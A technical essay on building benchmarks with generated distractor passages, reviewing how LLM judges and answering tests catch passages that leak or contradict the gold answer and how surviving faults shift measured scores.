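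Tests of general-purpose detectors also count errors that would not matter in a distractor. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) sorts the unsupported content that detectors miss into added details, overgeneralisations and subjective wording such as "cozy". Calling Velin's office cozy would not affect the gold answer, but an overgeneralisation such as "all the engineers in her firm came from Udine" could change it. A detector's overall miss rate therefore doesn't show how often it would miss the errors that matter in a distractor.

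### When the source never mentions a statement

A distractor almost always contains statements that the supporting document neither confirms nor contradicts. If the judge treats "not mentioned" as "false", it will reject acceptable passages for adding harmless details, such as a bridge or a colleague.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* avoids this mistake by requiring that specific evidence in the source paper contradict every wrong option. For each of its 194 questions, one model proposes four to six candidates by changing a number, category, direction of change, place or other detail of the correct answer. A separate check then applies the rule under the question's conditions, such as place and season, and rejects any candidate that a reasonable reading of the source paper could support. The benchmark's creators had no experts review a sample and acknowledge that the remaining error rate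 is unknown.

This rule applies to answer options, which have to be false, so a judge should reject an option if the source doesn't show whether it is true. Applying the rule unchanged to passages would lead the judge to reject acceptable ones, because a lack of evidence in the source is usually a reason to accept a passage.

| What the source does with a statement | If the statement is a wrong option | If the statement is in a distractor passage |
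|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | Keep the option | Reject the passage if the statement could change the answer |
| Never mentions it | Reject the option | Accept the passage, unless the statement makes a second answer defensible |
| Supports it | Reject the option if it answers the question | The statement is consistent, but it may disclose the answer |

The requirement to cite specific evidence does carry over. If the judge has to quote the line that a passage contradicts, it can't reject the passage merely because a detail is new. The judge also has to respect the question's conditions, since a passage about where Velin lived in 1954 does not contradict a document about where she was born.

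Models also make the reverse mistake of labeling evidence insufficient when it does settle a claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that this was the main error of language models on informal and scientific claims, where the retrieved evidence was often only loosely related. A judge with this tendency would let contradictions through a distractor filter. The paper attributes most of the failures it examined to faulty annotations, so the models may be better than their scores suggest.

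### How firm is the human standard?

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, generated documents to test how search agents handle poor evidence. Gemma-4-31B wrote each document to look trustworthy or not, and to be factual or not, where "factual" means true about the world. The model based factual documents on evidence supplied with the dataset and was instructed to introduce severe errors into non-factual ones. One non-factual example describes Claude Debussy as a Baroque composer who refused to use orchestral colour.

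Three annotators checked a random sample of 50 documents, with at least two people reading each one, for a total of 100 judgements. They saw the search query, the document and the supporting text for the original question.

| | Trustworthiness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended label | 96.4% | 85.5% |
| Agreement between annotators | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| Cohen's kappa between annotators | 0.86 | 0.64 |

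Most of the disagreements over factuality were about supposedly factual documents. Of the 69 judgements on these documents, 13 (19%) were "not factual". Of the 31 judgements on supposedly non-factual documents, only one was "factual".

The annotators may not have been wrong in those 13 cases. The intended label records what Gemma was told to write, and Gemma may have made an error in a document that was supposed to be accurate. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that some documents may be only partly correct. The annotators may also have treated claims that the supporting text didn't mention as false, a mistake that a judge can make too. This could happen because the document answered the agent's search query, while the supporting text belonged to the original question.

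A judge that matched the annotators' verdicts exactly would accept only 81% of the documents meant to be factual. Its specificity would look poor against the intended labels, even though every verdict might be correct. Anyone who tests a judge on documents generated to fit a label therefore has to check that the documents actually fit it.

Longer documents are also more likely to fail a yes-or-no check of the whole document. The documents in *DeepStress* are about 100 words long. If each contains eight claims and an annotator doubts 2.5% of claims, 1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 18% of documents will contain at least one doubtful claim, close to the 19% that the annotators rejected. At the same rate, practically every 9,000-word distractor would fail. For long passages, "Does anything in this text change the answer?" is therefore a better question for a judge or a person than "Is everything in this text true?",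 because it is much easier to apply consistently.

### Passages that make a second answer defensible

A passage can make another answer to the question defensible without contradicting the supporting document, as the passage about two engineers named Mara Velin does. The judge has to look for such answers to notice the problem, and a judge that only compares the passage with the gold answer may never do so.

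In FaithEval, Ming and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter existing texts so that they supported a new answer or no answer. GPT-4o mini then checked whether each text supported the intended answer (the "if" condition) and no other (the "only-if" condition). The texts that support no answer closely resemble distractor passages, because they stay on topic but leave out the information needed to answer the question.

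GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched GPT-4o's more than 95% of the time in a preliminary study, but this doesn't show that either was right, since two related models can make the same mistakes. Three crowdworkers also checked the same conditions for the texts with no answer and those with conflicting answers, and the majority decided. This left about 2,400 items with no answer and 1,500 with conflicting answers.

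That is a much stronger safeguard than an LLM judge alone, but the paper doesn't report how often people overruled GPT-4o mini. It reports over 98% agreement for the texts with no answer, but describes this in one place as agreement among the annotators and in another as agreement with them. Only the second would be much evidence of the texts' quality.

Answer options show how easily a generator can produce a second defensible answer. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) trained a model to write wrong options and had people rate how clearly wrong they were, from 1 to 5. The average was 5.00 for mathematics but 3.76 for common-sense questions. One common-sense question was why a man dressed in his best suit. The listed answer was that he had a meeting with an important client, but one of the "wrong" options, that his wife told him he had to wear it, is just as good an explanation. That set of options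 scored 1.

Distractors that mention a wrong answer in order to deny it, one of the kinds that Amiraz and colleagues generated, cause a related problem. "Several newspapers said that Velin was born in Udine. They were mistaken" is consistent with a birth in Trieste, but a judge could reject it because of the first sentence. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports disagreements between a model and human labels on texts that both support and oppose a claim. In one type of case, the end of the text negates what came earlier, and the model called this a contradiction while the human label was "support". The model wasn't obviously wrong, so a builder's rule has to cover passages that state a claim and then deny it.

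### How false alarms make a benchmark easier

Byun and Choi first tried to have GPT-4o rate their wrong options. It gave 123 of 700 sets a score of 1 or 2 on at least one criterion. For 32 of those, its stated reason was that the options were incorrect, as they were meant to be. For example, one question asked what returning war veterans did not have. The text said they had experience, ideology and weapons, so all three were good wrong options, but GPT-4o marked them down for being "incorrect answers".

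GPT-4o also marked options down for being slightly irrelevant when that was intentional. Byun and Choi suspected that it gave high scores to some options that were correct, though they didn't measure this. They therefore relied on human ratings and used GPT-4o only to help with translations. The 32 cases are a rough count because GPT-4o explained its scores afterwards, in response to a separate prompt, and its explanations may not be the real reasons for the scores.

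The prompt itself was also flawed, because it reserved the top score for options with "no chance of confusion" and gave lower scores to options that were confusing or close to the correct answer. A distractor is meant to confuse the reader without being right, so a filter that kept only top-scoring options would select the ones least likely to fool anyone.

A strict judge can also wrongly reject more of the distractor passages closest to the question, because these often differ from it in only one detail and are easy to mistake for contradictions.

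In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sound passages, 200 are close to the question and lower a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, while the other 800 lower it by 5. The average drop is 8 points. If the judge wrongly rejects 40% of the close passages and 2% of the others, it keeps 120 close passages and 784 others, and the average drop shrinks to (120 × 20 + 784 × 5) / 904 = 7.0 points. The judge's specificity is still 90%, which looks respectable, but the filter has reduced the average drop by about an eighth.

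Generating replacements doesn't restore that difficulty, because the new passages go through the same judge. If the pipeline redrafts each rejected passage, the drafts can move further from the question until the judge accepts one. Models then score well on the finished benchmark partly because the hardest distractors are missing.

No published study appears to have measured how much difficulty real filters remove in this way. GPT-4o's low precision on financial documents suggests that the loss could be substantial when a judge searches long texts for any error. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* advises against using such a detector as a silent filter, because it can suppress correct statements, and recommends having the detector explain its flags to a person who decides. Benchmark builders with limited time for human review would do well to read the rejected passages closest to the question,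 because any that were wrongly rejected are hard test cases they can restore.

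## Do a different judge, a better prompt or an answering test catch more?

A builder whose judge misses leaks can reword the prompt, have a model try to answer the question from the passage, or use another judge. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on material that resembles distractors, such as retrieved passages and exam questions. For indirect disclosure, an answering test with a proper control looks like the most useful addition, because it can catch a leak even when no sentence in the passage states the answer. But it also flags some harmless passages, and it can't show whether a passage leaks the answer to a question the model already gets right without the passage.

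### Is the passage enough to answer the question?

Many judges decide whether a passage "includes or implies" a given answer. *Sufficient Context* uses a better-defined test, in which a text is sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, and it may be wrong. The judge therefore doesn't need the gold answer.

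"Mara Velin was born in Udine" is sufficient in this sense, so a distractor filter using the same check would flag both passages that disclose the answer and passages that assert a rival one. The definition also covers inference, as long as the text states every step. In the researchers' example, a text saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to say where Bob was born, but it becomes enough if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. However, a text can count as insufficient if the answer depends on specialised knowledge that the text leaves out, so a strict judge could still fail to flag the passage about the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia.

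To compare possible judges, the researchers used the same 115 labelled cases on which they tested string search. They took the questions from four public datasets and made the set difficult, for example by including texts that name the subject of the question without answering it. The published rates imply that 62 texts were sufficient and 53 were not (another table in the paper implies 63 and 52), which gives these error counts:

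| Method | Uses the gold answer? | Precision | Recall | Sufficient texts missed | Insufficient texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example in the prompt | No | 0.935 | 0.935 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 0.885 | 0.871 | 8 | 7 |
| FLAMe, a model trained for grading | No | 0.853 | 0.935 | 4 | 10 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 0.938 | 0.726 | 17 | 3 |
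| Search for the answer string | Yes | 0.870 | 0.758 | 15 | 7 |

TRUE-NLI, an entailment model that decides whether one text implies another, made few false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the sufficient texts. It missed some of these because of how sufficiency is defined. A text can count as sufficient by supporting a plausible answer, yet not imply the gold answer, if the gold answer is wrong or concerns another person with the same name.

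Gemini's precision would be lower on a batch of distractors with few leaks, because more than half of the texts in this test were sufficient. At the same error rates, in a batch of 1,000 passages with 40 leaks, Gemini would flag about 37 leaks and 72 sound passages, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

Adding one example to the prompt halved the number of sufficient texts that Gemini missed. The question in the example is when the publisher of a Roald Dahl booklet on railway safety ceased to exist. Answering it takes two steps, because the text names the publisher in one place and gives its closing year in another. The prompt also tells the model to list and answer any smaller questions, including arithmetic, before it decides. A judge looking for indirect disclosure needs to do much the same. But the improvement was four texts, which is too few to show how much the example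 helped.

FLAMe can read only short texts, so the researchers split each text into 1,600-token pieces and called the whole text sufficient if any piece was sufficient. Splitting could help the judge catch a leak in a single clause of a long distractor, but it misses leaks that depend on combining clues from different pieces. It also produces more false alarms. A 12,000-token distractor has eight pieces, so if the judge wrongly flags 3% of pieces, it will flag 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22% of sound distractors of that length.

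Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from May 2024, and there appear to be no available results for a current model on these 115 cases. A current model would probably do better, but with only four misses left, the set is too small and too easy to show by how much.

### Having a model answer from the passage

In an answering test, a model tries to answer the question from the passage alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PixelRAG*, used a version of this test to clean hard negatives for a search system that works on screenshots of web pages:

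1. GPT-4o sees a screenshot and the question, and either gives a short answer or replies that it cannot answer.
2. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o sees the same screenshot, the question and the answer it gave. It labels the answer as correct, wrong or impossible to verify from the image.
3. If the label is "correct", the researchers drop the screenshot, because it answers the question. Otherwise they keep it as a hard negative.

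They took the top 20 search results for each question, left out the page the question came from, and kept the first two remaining results.

GPT-4o grades the answer against the screenshot instead of a gold answer. If a page wrongly said that Velin was born in Udine, GPT-4o would probably answer "Udine" and grade that as correct, so the researchers would drop the page. A distractor filter should usually drop it too, but as a contradiction, not a leak. Grading against the screenshot also guards against answers from memory, since GPT-4o has to find support in the image.

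Both prompts tell GPT-4o to answer only from what it is shown and to say it cannot answer otherwise. That restriction is reasonable for a search system, but it lets the passage about the regional capital through, as does the ban on outside knowledge in Gao and colleagues' prompt. To catch such a passage, a builder has to lift the restriction and find another way to distinguish answers the passage gives away from answers the model could give without it.

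Wang and colleagues also run the two prompts on the page each question came from and discard the question if GPT-4o fails. Benchmark builders could use this as a control, because a model that can't answer from the supporting document won't reliably detect a leak either.

Choi and colleagues have Qwen3 quote evidence from each passage instead of answering. It must copy one continuous span, preferably of one to three sentences, or output "NO_ANSWER". This makes the verdict much easier to check, because a program can confirm that the quoted words are in the passage and a person can read a few sentences instead of 9,000 words.

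The instruction is very broad. The span may be a partial answer or supporting evidence, and "NO_ANSWER" is only for passages with nothing relevant to answering. A model that followed it would quote the sentence about the regional capital, but also sentences from many good distractors. Qwen3-32B reclassified or removed 38% of hard negatives, and the smaller Qwen3-8B reclassified or removed 70%. A distractor filter would need a narrower instruction, or a second step that decides whether the quoted span reveals the answer.

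Some evidence suggests that quoting helps. Choi and colleagues trained search models on data from two versions of their pipeline, one that ranked the quoted spans and one that ranked whole passages. The average score was 0.521 with the spans and 0.516 with whole passages, and the spans did better on 11 of 16 test sets. The gain is small, and the quality of the search models is only an indirect measure of the judge's accuracy.

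Their pipeline also cuts each passage to the search model's maximum input length. This is harmless in training, where the search model never processes the rest, but it could leave most of a long distractor unchecked.

### When a right answer is not a leak

Models often answer correctly even when the text they are given doesn't contain enough information. In *Sufficient Context*, leading models were right in 35% to 62% of the cases that Gemini had labelled insufficient. An answering test that counted every right answer as a leak would therefore reject a large share of harmless passages.

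The researchers think the main reason is that the models already knew the answers. Some questions are also easy to guess, such as which of two bands has more members, and some of Gemini's labels were wrong. On the 52 texts that people labelled insufficient, the five models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. The researchers describe those questions as challenging and dependent on context, so the size of the problem varies with the questions.

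In other cases, the text supplied part of what the model needed. One question is about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model can answer if it already has information about the series. The text is insufficient by definition, but it would be a leak if used as a distractor, because it helps the model reach the answer.

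To separate this kind of help from memory, the builder has to ask each question again without the passage. Here is an invented run with 100 questions, each with one distractor and no other documents:

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the passage | 32 | 6 |
| Wrong without the passage | 9 | 53 |

The model answered 41 questions correctly with the passage. It got 9 of these wrong without the passage, so those 9 are the suspected leaks. The test can't detect leaks in the 32 questions that the model got right both times, because the passage could state the answer outright without changing the result. To test them, the builder needs a model that doesn't know the answers. The passages for the 6 questions that went from right to wrong are also worth reading. They may only have distracted the model, as intended, but they may also have changed the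 correct answer.

Some of the 9 will be due to luck. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be wrong without the passage and right with it 25% of the time. Repeated attempts reduce this problem. If the model is right in 5 of 10 attempts without the passage and 6 of 10 with it, the difference means little, but 10 of 10 with it is hard to explain by guessing.

The model also has to be equally likely to guess in both runs. In *Sufficient Context*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when it had no text, but only 52% when it had retrieved text. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%. A model that guesses only when given text will seem to have learned something from it. The builder can require an answer in both runs, or use an unrelated passage of the same length in the comparison run.

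The table shows how each method should treat some of the Velin passages, assuming the model follows its instructions and can recall the regional capital. Velin is invented, so no model can recall her birthplace.

| Passage | Right verdict | Sufficiency judge | Answer, then grade against the passage | Answer with and without the passage | Quote a relevant span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velin was a native of "Triest" | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
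| She was born in the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia | Reject | Unclear | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| She was born in the same city as Livia Sorn, whose birthplace is in another distractor | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| She inspected cranes in Trieste | Accept | Accept | Accept | Unclear, since the model may guess Trieste | Unclear |
| She was born in Udine, and no other document refutes this | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

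The sufficiency judge and the paired answering test work well together because they make different mistakes. The paired test accounts for outside knowledge, and the sufficiency judge catches rival answers. Both can also catch the Sorn pair if the builder gives the model all of a question's distractors at once.

### Separate questions for separate faults

A judge may overlook some faults when one prompt covers several. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, give some evidence that separate checks help. They had GPT-4 Turbo imitate two human-written reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. It wrote several candidates for each item, and a language model then filtered them, using a separate call for each criterion. After each change to the prompts, one author checked 16 of the results against the original annotation guidelines.

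The share of valid questions about negation rose from 37.5% to 68.7% when the team introduced three filters, and to 81.2% when they added a fourth to remove questions that restated the negation. For questions about quantities, the share rose from 75% to 100% with a filter to remove those that needed outside knowledge. Each change amounts to a few questions in a batch of 16, so these results are only suggestive.

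The results on larger samples were lower. When the author checked at least 100 questions of each type, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions were valid. A builder who adjusts a prompt until it works on a few examples therefore has to test it on new ones. Across all seven types of generated text, between 65.0% and 98.2% of the items accepted by the filter were valid. The faults were breaches of the annotation guidelines, not disclosures of an answer.

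Separate prompts could check whether a distractor states the answer, lets a reader calculate it, rules out every alternative, or gives a clue that common knowledge would complete. No published experiment appears to have measured whether using separate prompts catches more indirect disclosure. It would probably cause more false alarms. If each of four prompts wrongly rejects a different 2% of sound passages, together they reject 8%.

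Gill and colleagues also leave open whether their structured prompts and filters made the questions easier. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.7 out of 100 on the quantity questions people wrote and 83.0 on the generated ones.

### Why a different judge may make the same mistakes

A generator that follows its instructions leaves out the clues it can identify as giving the answer away. The leaks that remain are often ones it missed, so a judge based on the same model starts with the cases that are hardest for it. But the judge has an easier task than the generator because it can concentrate on finding leaks. Holtzman and West's experiment showed that a model can often pick up hints in its own stories when it has to guess the secret.

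Gill and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet reliably validate their own output. Schmidt (2026) therefore used different models to write and check questions in *ActuBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote actuarial exam questions and their wrong options, and OpenAI's o3 checked them for ambiguity, factual errors, missing assumptions and unsuitable options. o3 flagged about three in five questions and just under half of the option sets.

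Schmidt reports that this was substantially more than when a model checked its own drafts in preliminary tests, but gives no figures for those tests. The paper also reports no human check of the flags. The higher rejection rate alone doesn't show that o3 found more real faults, because some of the additional flags may be false alarms.

Using a different model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without access to the correct answers. They then compared the marks with a measure of how similar each pair of models was:

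κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice version of the question, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracy if their mistakes were unrelated. A positive value means that the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The relationship held after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate.

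*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. This happens most often when the judge and the generator come from the same provider or family. Showing the judge the gold answer prevents many of these errors, but it may not help if both models fail to connect a clue with the answer.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two current judges may each miss fewer leaks than two older ones, but they are likely to have a larger share of their misses in common.

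### Combining judges

How much a second judge helps depends on this overlap and on how the builder combines the verdicts. If each judge misses a share *m* of the leaks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). The table uses two judges, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and applies the same correlation to their false alarms.

| Rule for rejecting a passage | Correlation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
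|---|---|---|---|
| One judge rejects it, with no second judge | – | 80% | 95% |
| Either judge rejects it | 0 | 96% | 90.3% |
| Either judge rejects it | 0.5 | 88% | 92.6% |
| Both judges reject it | 0 | 64% | 99.8% |
| Both judges reject it | 0.5 | 72% | 97.4% |

If the builder rejects a passage when either judge objects, adding a second judge catches more leaks. However, the gain is only half as large when the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 as when their errors are unrelated. If the builder rejects a passage only when both judges object, adding the second judge reduces false alarms but lets more leaks through. Yao and colleagues used the stricter first rule, keeping only items that several models had passed. People found few faults in the remaining items, but the benefit of the additional models is unknown because there was no comparison with a single judge.

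Thakur and colleagues used a two-stage check called a cascade, in which GPT-4o reread only what GPT-4o-mini had flagged, so it works like the rule that both judges must object. GPT-4o-mini flagged 449,000 of about 676,000 queries. GPT-4o confirmed a problem in 356,000 of these and cleared the other 93,000, about a fifth. The share it cleared ranged from 17% on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, to 83% on SciDocsRR, a much smaller set built from scientific papers.

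GPT-4o wasn't run on the other 227,000 queries, so any answers GPT-4o-mini missed there stayed in the data as hard negatives. A cascade like this can't catch more leaks than its first judge does. If the first judge catches 60% of leaks and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 54%.

This trade makes sense for training data, where reading everything with the better model would be expensive, but much less sense for a benchmark. At the prices Thakur and colleagues list for May 2025, reading 2,766 distractors of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $166 with GPT-4o and $20 with GPT-4o-mini. A builder who does want two stages would do better to have the stronger judge read the passages the weaker one accepted, since that is where the missed leaks are.

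### What carries over to newer judges

Newer models are probably better judges, but the direct evidence is limited. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with and without a thinking mode, in which they reason before giving a verdict. Thinking made their verdicts less affected by irrelevant features, such as the order or length of the answers they were comparing. In a difficult category of test, their verdicts were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent. But a consistent judge can still miss the same leak every time, so this doesn't show that thinking helps judges catch more faulty passages.

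Reasoning may help more in an answering test, where the model has to work out the answer. In ActuBench, Schmidt tested six models on multiple-choice questions with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and cost about two and a half times as much. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly worse.

A recent release date is a poor guide to a judge's quality. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was about twice that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The published error rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o therefore can't be used to estimate a current judge's error rate, even with an allowance for general progress. The builder has to measure the chosen model's error rate with the actual prompt, for example on passages with planted leaks.

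The older results are still useful where the procedure causes the error. A newer judge that follows a prompt limited to visible answers will also accept the passage about the regional capital. It won't find a leak in text that the pipeline cut off, or in a passage that a weaker first judge never sent on. The comparison between string search and a judge is also still useful, because string search would miss the same 15 texts today.

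## How many faulty passages survive the filter, and how do they change the scores?

Papers that report how their filter performed often give only the share of passages that the judge rejected, such as 2.7% for NoisyBench. That share is a poor measure of how many faulty passages remain, because it includes sound passages rejected by mistake and leaves out faulty ones that the judge missed.

### From the rejected share to the residual fault rate

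Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge correctly rejects a share *ps* of all candidates. It also rejects a share 1 − *c* of the sound passages, which make up 1 − *p* of the candidates. The rejected share is therefore

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

The judge accepts the other 1 − *r*. These include the faults it missed, which are a share *p*(1 − *s*) of all candidates, so the residual fault rate is

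*f* = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*)

Very different values of *p*, *s* and *c* can produce the same rejected share. The inputs in this table are invented and are not estimates for NoisyBench or any other benchmark.

| | Careful generator, sensitive judge | Average generator, average judge | Careless generator, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | 0.5% | 4% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | 90% | 60% | 13% |
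| Specificity (*c*) | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Rejected share (*r*) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Real faults among the rejected passages | 16% | 89% | 97% |
| Residual fault rate (*f*) | 0.05% | 1.6% | 18% |

A builder who read only the rejected passages would get the wrong impression of how many faulty ones remain in the benchmark. The lenient judge is correct in 97% of its rejections, yet nearly a fifth of the passages it accepts are faulty. Five in six of the sensitive judge's rejections are mistaken, but it leaves almost no faulty passages in the finished benchmark.

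A builder who knows *s* and *c* can solve the first equation for the base rate:

*p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models. It works poorly when the judge can hardly tell faulty passages from sound ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. The lenient judge's denominator is only 0.129. If the builder estimated that judge's sensitivity as 10% instead of 13%, the estimated base rate would rise from 20% to 26%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator.

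### What people find among accepted items

A simpler method is to have people read a sample of what the judge accepted. *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, did this for two LLM filters, one for the information that goes into the benchmark and one for the questions. Neither filter checked distractors. Eight researchers judged 480 items, half of which the filters had rejected. Of the 120 accepted items at each stage, 8 (about 7%) were faulty at one stage and 12 (10%) at the other.

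The paper gives a lower figure of 4.2% because it divides the 20 missed faults by all 480 items, including the rejected ones. The sampling may also overstate the share of faults that the filters catch in practice. The information filter caught 89.6% of the faults in the sample, but if it normally rejects only 10% of items, and the error rates among accepted and rejected items stay the same, it would catch about 49%.

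*EXCISE* (2026) is more relevant here because its distractors are generated, although each is a single sentence of about 16 to 20 words. GPT-OSS-120B wrote sentences that hint at a wrong answer to a medical exam question. It then checked which options each sentence pointed to, with the options listed in forward and reverse order, and discarded any sentence that pointed to the gold answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology independently read 100 of the finished questions, and neither found a sentence that changed the correct option.

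Zero faults in 100 is compatible with a true fault rate of up to 3.6%. The distractors lowered the accuracy of nine models by about 20 to 30 points, averaged over two types of distractor. Distractors that changed the correct answer could therefore explain at most 3.6 points of that drop. The students were not asked whether a sentence gave the answer away, so the result covers only factual consistency.

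### How leaks hide part of a drop

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly without distractors, 40% with sound distractors and 90% with distractors that leak the answer. If 18% of the distractors leak, the measured accuracy is

0.82 × 40% + 0.18 × 90% = 49%

The benchmark then shows a drop of 31 points instead of the true 40. Accuracy is 50 points higher with a leak than without one, so each percentage point in the leak rate adds half a point to the score. A leak rate of 1.6% would add only 0.8 points.

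The assumed 90% accuracy is realistic for leaks that state the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web during a test and sometimes open a page containing both the question and its answer. These pages are not distractors, but they affect the score in the same way. On MedQA, which consists of medical licensing questions, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch had an accuracy of 7.7% in the turn before it found such a page and 89.7% afterwards. The first figure is lowered by counting the agent as wrong when it had not yet given an answer. On the harder MedXpertQA, accuracy rose from 8% to 48%.

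The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller. On MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to about 24% of 2,089 questions and scored 87.3% overall. The published counts imply a score of about 85% on the other questions, so the leaks raised the total by only two or three points. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without it. Leaks can raise scores more in a distractor benchmark, because sound distractors lower the accuracy a model reaches without leaks.

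The paper's headline claim is that contamination inflates performance by up to 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score on 149 biology and chemistry questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which its searches returned no links to benchmark material (20.8%). Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, and removing them would lower the overall score to 23.3%. The rest of the gap could come from differences between the questions.

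### When the passage makes the gold answer wrong

A passage that changes the correct answer lowers the score instead. Suppose the same model's accuracy is 5% on items with such passages. If these items make up 18% of the benchmark, measured accuracy is 0.82 × 40% + 0.18 × 5% = 33.7%, and the measured drop is 46 points.

The effects of leaks and contradictions on measured accuracy can also cancel out. With 7% leaking passages and 10% contradictory ones, measured accuracy is 40%, the same as with no faults, even though one item in six is defective. A plausible average score is therefore weak evidence that the passages are sound.

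A single passage can both contradict the gold answer and disclose it, as "Velin was not born in Trieste" does when the gold answer is Trieste. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in the text supplied to a model. Accuracy on MedQA fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the new document conflicted with the evidence. But accuracy was often higher when the document negated the evidence, apparently because the model could still pick out the right name.

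Some distractors in the well-known *Lost in the Middle* (2023) experiments, taken from a late-2018 copy of Wikipedia, contradicted the gold answers. One question asked which American football team Robert Griffin III played for. The gold answer was that he was a free agent, but Wikipedia listed him with the Baltimore Ravens. Repeating the experiment with only unambiguous questions led to similar conclusions. The paper compared accuracy across positions of the supporting document, and the same faulty questions appeared at every position, so the errors would mostly have cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a comparison between scores with and without distractors, because the contradictory passages would appear in only one condition.

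The risk is greater when a builder keeps only the items that models fail, since a model can fail an item because its gold answer is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built this way. Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its original errors were on images with no correct accepted answer. Pipelines like *EXCISE*, which choose the distractor most likely to mislead a reference model, could favour contradictory passages in the same way.

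### Scores before and after cleaning

No published study appears to have removed generated distractors that leak the answer or are contradictory from a benchmark and then rescored the models. The closest case for leaks is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which coding agents fix software using problem reports. Some of those reports, or the comments below them, contain the solution.

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) excluded a GPT-4-based agent's suspicious successes, which included leaked solutions and wrong fixes that passed weak tests. The agent's score fell from 18% to 9.33% on the benchmark's Lite version and from 22.4% to 10.0% on its Verified version. Leaks could account for at most 6.0 and 7.4 points of these drops, because the reviewers found the solution in only 18 of the 300 reports in Lite and 37 of the 500 in Verified.

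*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result for the original SWE-bench, where 32.67% of one agent's successes involved a leaked solution. Removing these and the successes that passed only weak tests lowered the score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The paper adds that keeping reports that leak the solution may be valid if reports in actual use are equally explicit.

The size of these reductions depends on how the researchers treat the leaked questions. Suppose a distractor benchmark has 1,000 questions, 180 of them with leaking passages, and the model from the earlier example answers 490 correctly, including 162 of the leaked ones. Removing the leaked questions leaves 328 correct out of 820, or 40%, which is the true score if the leaked questions are as hard as the others. Counting every leaked question as wrong gives 328 out of 1,000, or 32.8%, which is too low because the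 model would have answered some of those questions without the leak. Replacing the faulty passages and running the test again avoids both the undercount and the assumption about difficulty.

Benchmarks also contain faults that cause correct responses to fail, and removing these raises scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems in 25.7%. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Some of this increase may come from removing tasks that were sound but difficult. Only 58% of an earlier Claude model's findings strictly matched repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made independently, though the maintainers had not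 looked for every fault.

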